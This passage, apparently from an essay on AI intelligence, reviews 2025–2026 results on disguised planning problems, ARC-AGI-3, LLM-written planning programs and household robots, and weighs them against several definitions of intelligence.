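A model may do well on such tests because it was trained on similar problems and can reproduce their solutions. Researchers can reduce this risk by replacing every meaningful name in a problem with a meaningless one while keeping the problem's structure. For example, "(at dog kitchen)" might become "(p2 o1 o3)". A planner that works from the rules should still be able to solve the disguised problem, but one that relies on what it learned in training about dogs and kitchens should struggle.

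*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) reports how successive OpenAI models performed on problems from an international planning competition and on disguised versions of the same problems.

| Model | Standard problems solved | Disguised problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |

GPT-4.1's result is what we would expect if it depended on familiar names. GPT-5 still solved about three quarters as many problems when the names were disguised, so it can't have depended on them as much. The researchers think its training in reasoning probably explains most of the improvement.

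Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did even better on disguised problems, but it recognised four of the problem types despite the disguise, so memory may have helped with those. On the four types it didn't recognise, it solved only seven fewer problems in total when they were disguised.

Some of the models' correct plans had more than 200 steps. A planner that got each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would complete a 200-step plan only about 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰). A model also couldn't have stored every possible plan of that length. The long plans and the disguised problems together are good evidence that the models compare possible actions by working out the result of each, which is what planning means here.

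These problems are difficult, but they come with a complete list of rules, and nothing unexpected, such as a bridge washing away, happens while the model carries out its plan. So they don't involve adverse conditions in the narrower sense.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small computer games with no instructions. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) explains that an agent therefore has to explore to find out what its actions do, guess the goal from occasional feedback, and then plan several moves ahead. Each game has a series of levels, so what the agent learns on one can help with the next.

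*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) scores agents by how efficiently they use their actions compared with people, so an agent that finishes a game by trying everything scores lower than one that quickly works out the rules. This follows Chollet's idea that intelligence is efficiency at learning new skills. Frontier models scored below 1% when the test came out in March 2026.

That is a poor guide to what later models can do, because scores on tests like this can rise quickly. The first version, ARC-AGI-1, used fixed puzzles instead of games, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* reports that most approaches scored below 20% on it until 2024. That December, as Bakshi recounts, OpenAI's o3 scored about 87.5% using an enormous amount of computing. Similar models then scored no more than about 20% on ARC-AGI-2, which its designers had built to defeat brute-force search.

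Bakshi concludes that extra computing raised the first score without making the models learn efficiently. Counting actions, as ARC-AGI-3 does, solves only part of this problem, since a model could take fewer actions by computing for longer before each one.

To do well on ARC-AGI-3, a program has to explore, work out a goal and plan for it, none of which requires a physical body. It still has to act, because an agent that never pressed a key would learn nothing about these games.

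### Tools made of code

Programs can also make things, including other programs. Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, asked language models to write a program that would solve every problem of a certain type, instead of planning each one separately. Any plan these programs produce provably follows the rules of the problem. With the same time and memory limits, they solved more competition problems than ordinary planning software, and they could handle problems with several hundred objects. To the researchers' surprise, the models sometimes planned better when meaningless symbols replaced the words in a problem.

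A program written to solve later problems works much like a tool, although nobody can hold it. Bergson admired manufactured tools because they can take any shape and serve any purpose, and software is more adaptable than a stone axe in both respects. He could also have called a program that writes other programs a tool for making tools. Someone who requires tools to be physical would have to explain why the material matters more than the flexibility Bergson valued.

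This kind of action does depend on other people's work. A program can sell data online because people have already built computers, payment systems and websites that respond to text, unlike ordinary objects such as kitchen drawers.

### Robots in unfamiliar homes

Robots have made progress in homes, but much less evenly. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) reports that Figure's robots completed 56% of whole tasks in 30 homes they had not seen before. Figure ran the test itself and counted any attempt that needed a safety intervention as a failure. A family would notice that many failures, but the robots may still be fairly reliable at each step, because one mistake can ruin a long task. For example, a robot that succeeded independently at each of ten steps 94% of the time would finish the whole task about 54% of the time.

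Another company, 1X, sells a humanoid called NEO, which an expert supervises remotely during chores it can't yet do alone. *MIT Technology Review* judged that NEO still needed a remote operator for most tasks. In October 2026, Tsai, Lyu and colleagues wrote in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* that completing unfamiliar household tasks reliably was still a challenge for the field.

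The remote operator's success suggests that programs lack more than hands. When she uses the same robot to finish a chore that it couldn't finish alone, its arms were good enough but its control was lacking. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* says that much of what operators supply is interpreting what the household wants, deciding where things go, putting the steps in order and checking the result. Operators also guide the robot's movements, so their success doesn't show how much of the problem is planning and how much is fine control.

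*HomeLoop* (2026), a simulation, separates the robot's body from its decisions more clearly. Gemma, a language model from Google, controlled a simulated household robot in ten homes besides the main house. It was tested only on combinations of home and task that a scripted program had already completed, so success was known to be possible. Of the 11 tasks Gemma had passed in the main house, it failed 9 in at least one other home. In seven of the eight homes where it faced one cooking task, it switched off the stove while someone was using it, which showed bad judgement rather than clumsiness.

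Better control can make a large difference even to delicate work. *PyRUA-REAL* (2026) compares robot-control programs before and after a round of improvements, using the same arrangements of objects each time. These are some of the success rates:

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stack bowls | 0% | 86% |
| Fasten screws | 9% | 82% |
| Pour liquid into a cup | 59% | 100% |
| Fold clothes | 41% | 59% |
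| Insert a key | 0% | 18% |
| Make toast | 29% | 29% |
| Store a laptop and headphones | 0% | 0% |

The programs got some of their distance information from a simulator, so these figures may not hold in a real kitchen. They do show that a robot's skill with screws can depend heavily on its program. The last two rows are harder to interpret, because an unchanged score could come from a poor program, an unsuitable gripper or a difficult task.

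Robots probably also lag behind text programs because they have fewer examples to learn from. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes a competition in which robots attempt 100 simulated household activities, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. People first steered the robot through each activity 200 times, which gave the competitors about 1,950 hours of examples. One person working eight hours a day could record that much in about eight months, whereas language models learn from a large part of what people have put on the internet.

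### What the definitions make of the gap

McCarthy defines intelligence as the computational part of achieving goals, so his definition covers many of the mistakes robots make. If two programs control the same robot arm and one is far better at fastening screws, that program shows more intelligence at the task. A weak motor in the arm wouldn't make either program less intelligent.

By Legg and Hutter's definition, a text program that fails in kitchens is less intelligent than one that succeeds in them and does equally well at everything else. How much less depends on the weight their formula gives to kitchens. A realistic kitchen would take a very long program to describe, so it would get almost no weight, and the same is true of a realistic conversation or a large software project. The formula is therefore little help in judging whether today's programs are more intelligent than today's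 robots, although it implies that physical failures matter in principle.

By Chollet's definition, the number of examples the robots need matters more than their success rate. An adult who had never used a particular toaster wouldn't need 200 demonstrations. The comparison is partly unfair to the robot, because the adult has used her arms all her life, while the robot has to learn what its arms can do. But on Chollet's view, slow learning is still a weakness in intelligence, whether the skill is using a toaster or playing a computer game.

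By Wang's definition, which emphasizes the ability to adapt, working in an unfamiliar home is a better test of intelligence than solving a competition planning problem. In a home, a robot has incomplete information and little time, and a resident may walk in and start cooking. A planning problem that states every rule tests adaptation much less, even if the plan takes 200 steps.

People with an action-centred view can point out that grasping and pouring are much harder than they look. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that chess and mathematics are fairly easy for computers, but things people do without effort take enormous computing power. We may undervalue manual skill because it comes so easily to us, and the robots' failures are a good reason to value it more.

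Under the action-centred definition, a robot that stacks bowls has some intelligence, while a program that learns a game without instructions and plans its way through it has none, because the program doesn't handle physical objects. Connecting the program to a robot arm that pressed the same keys would make it intelligent, even though its choices would be no better than before.
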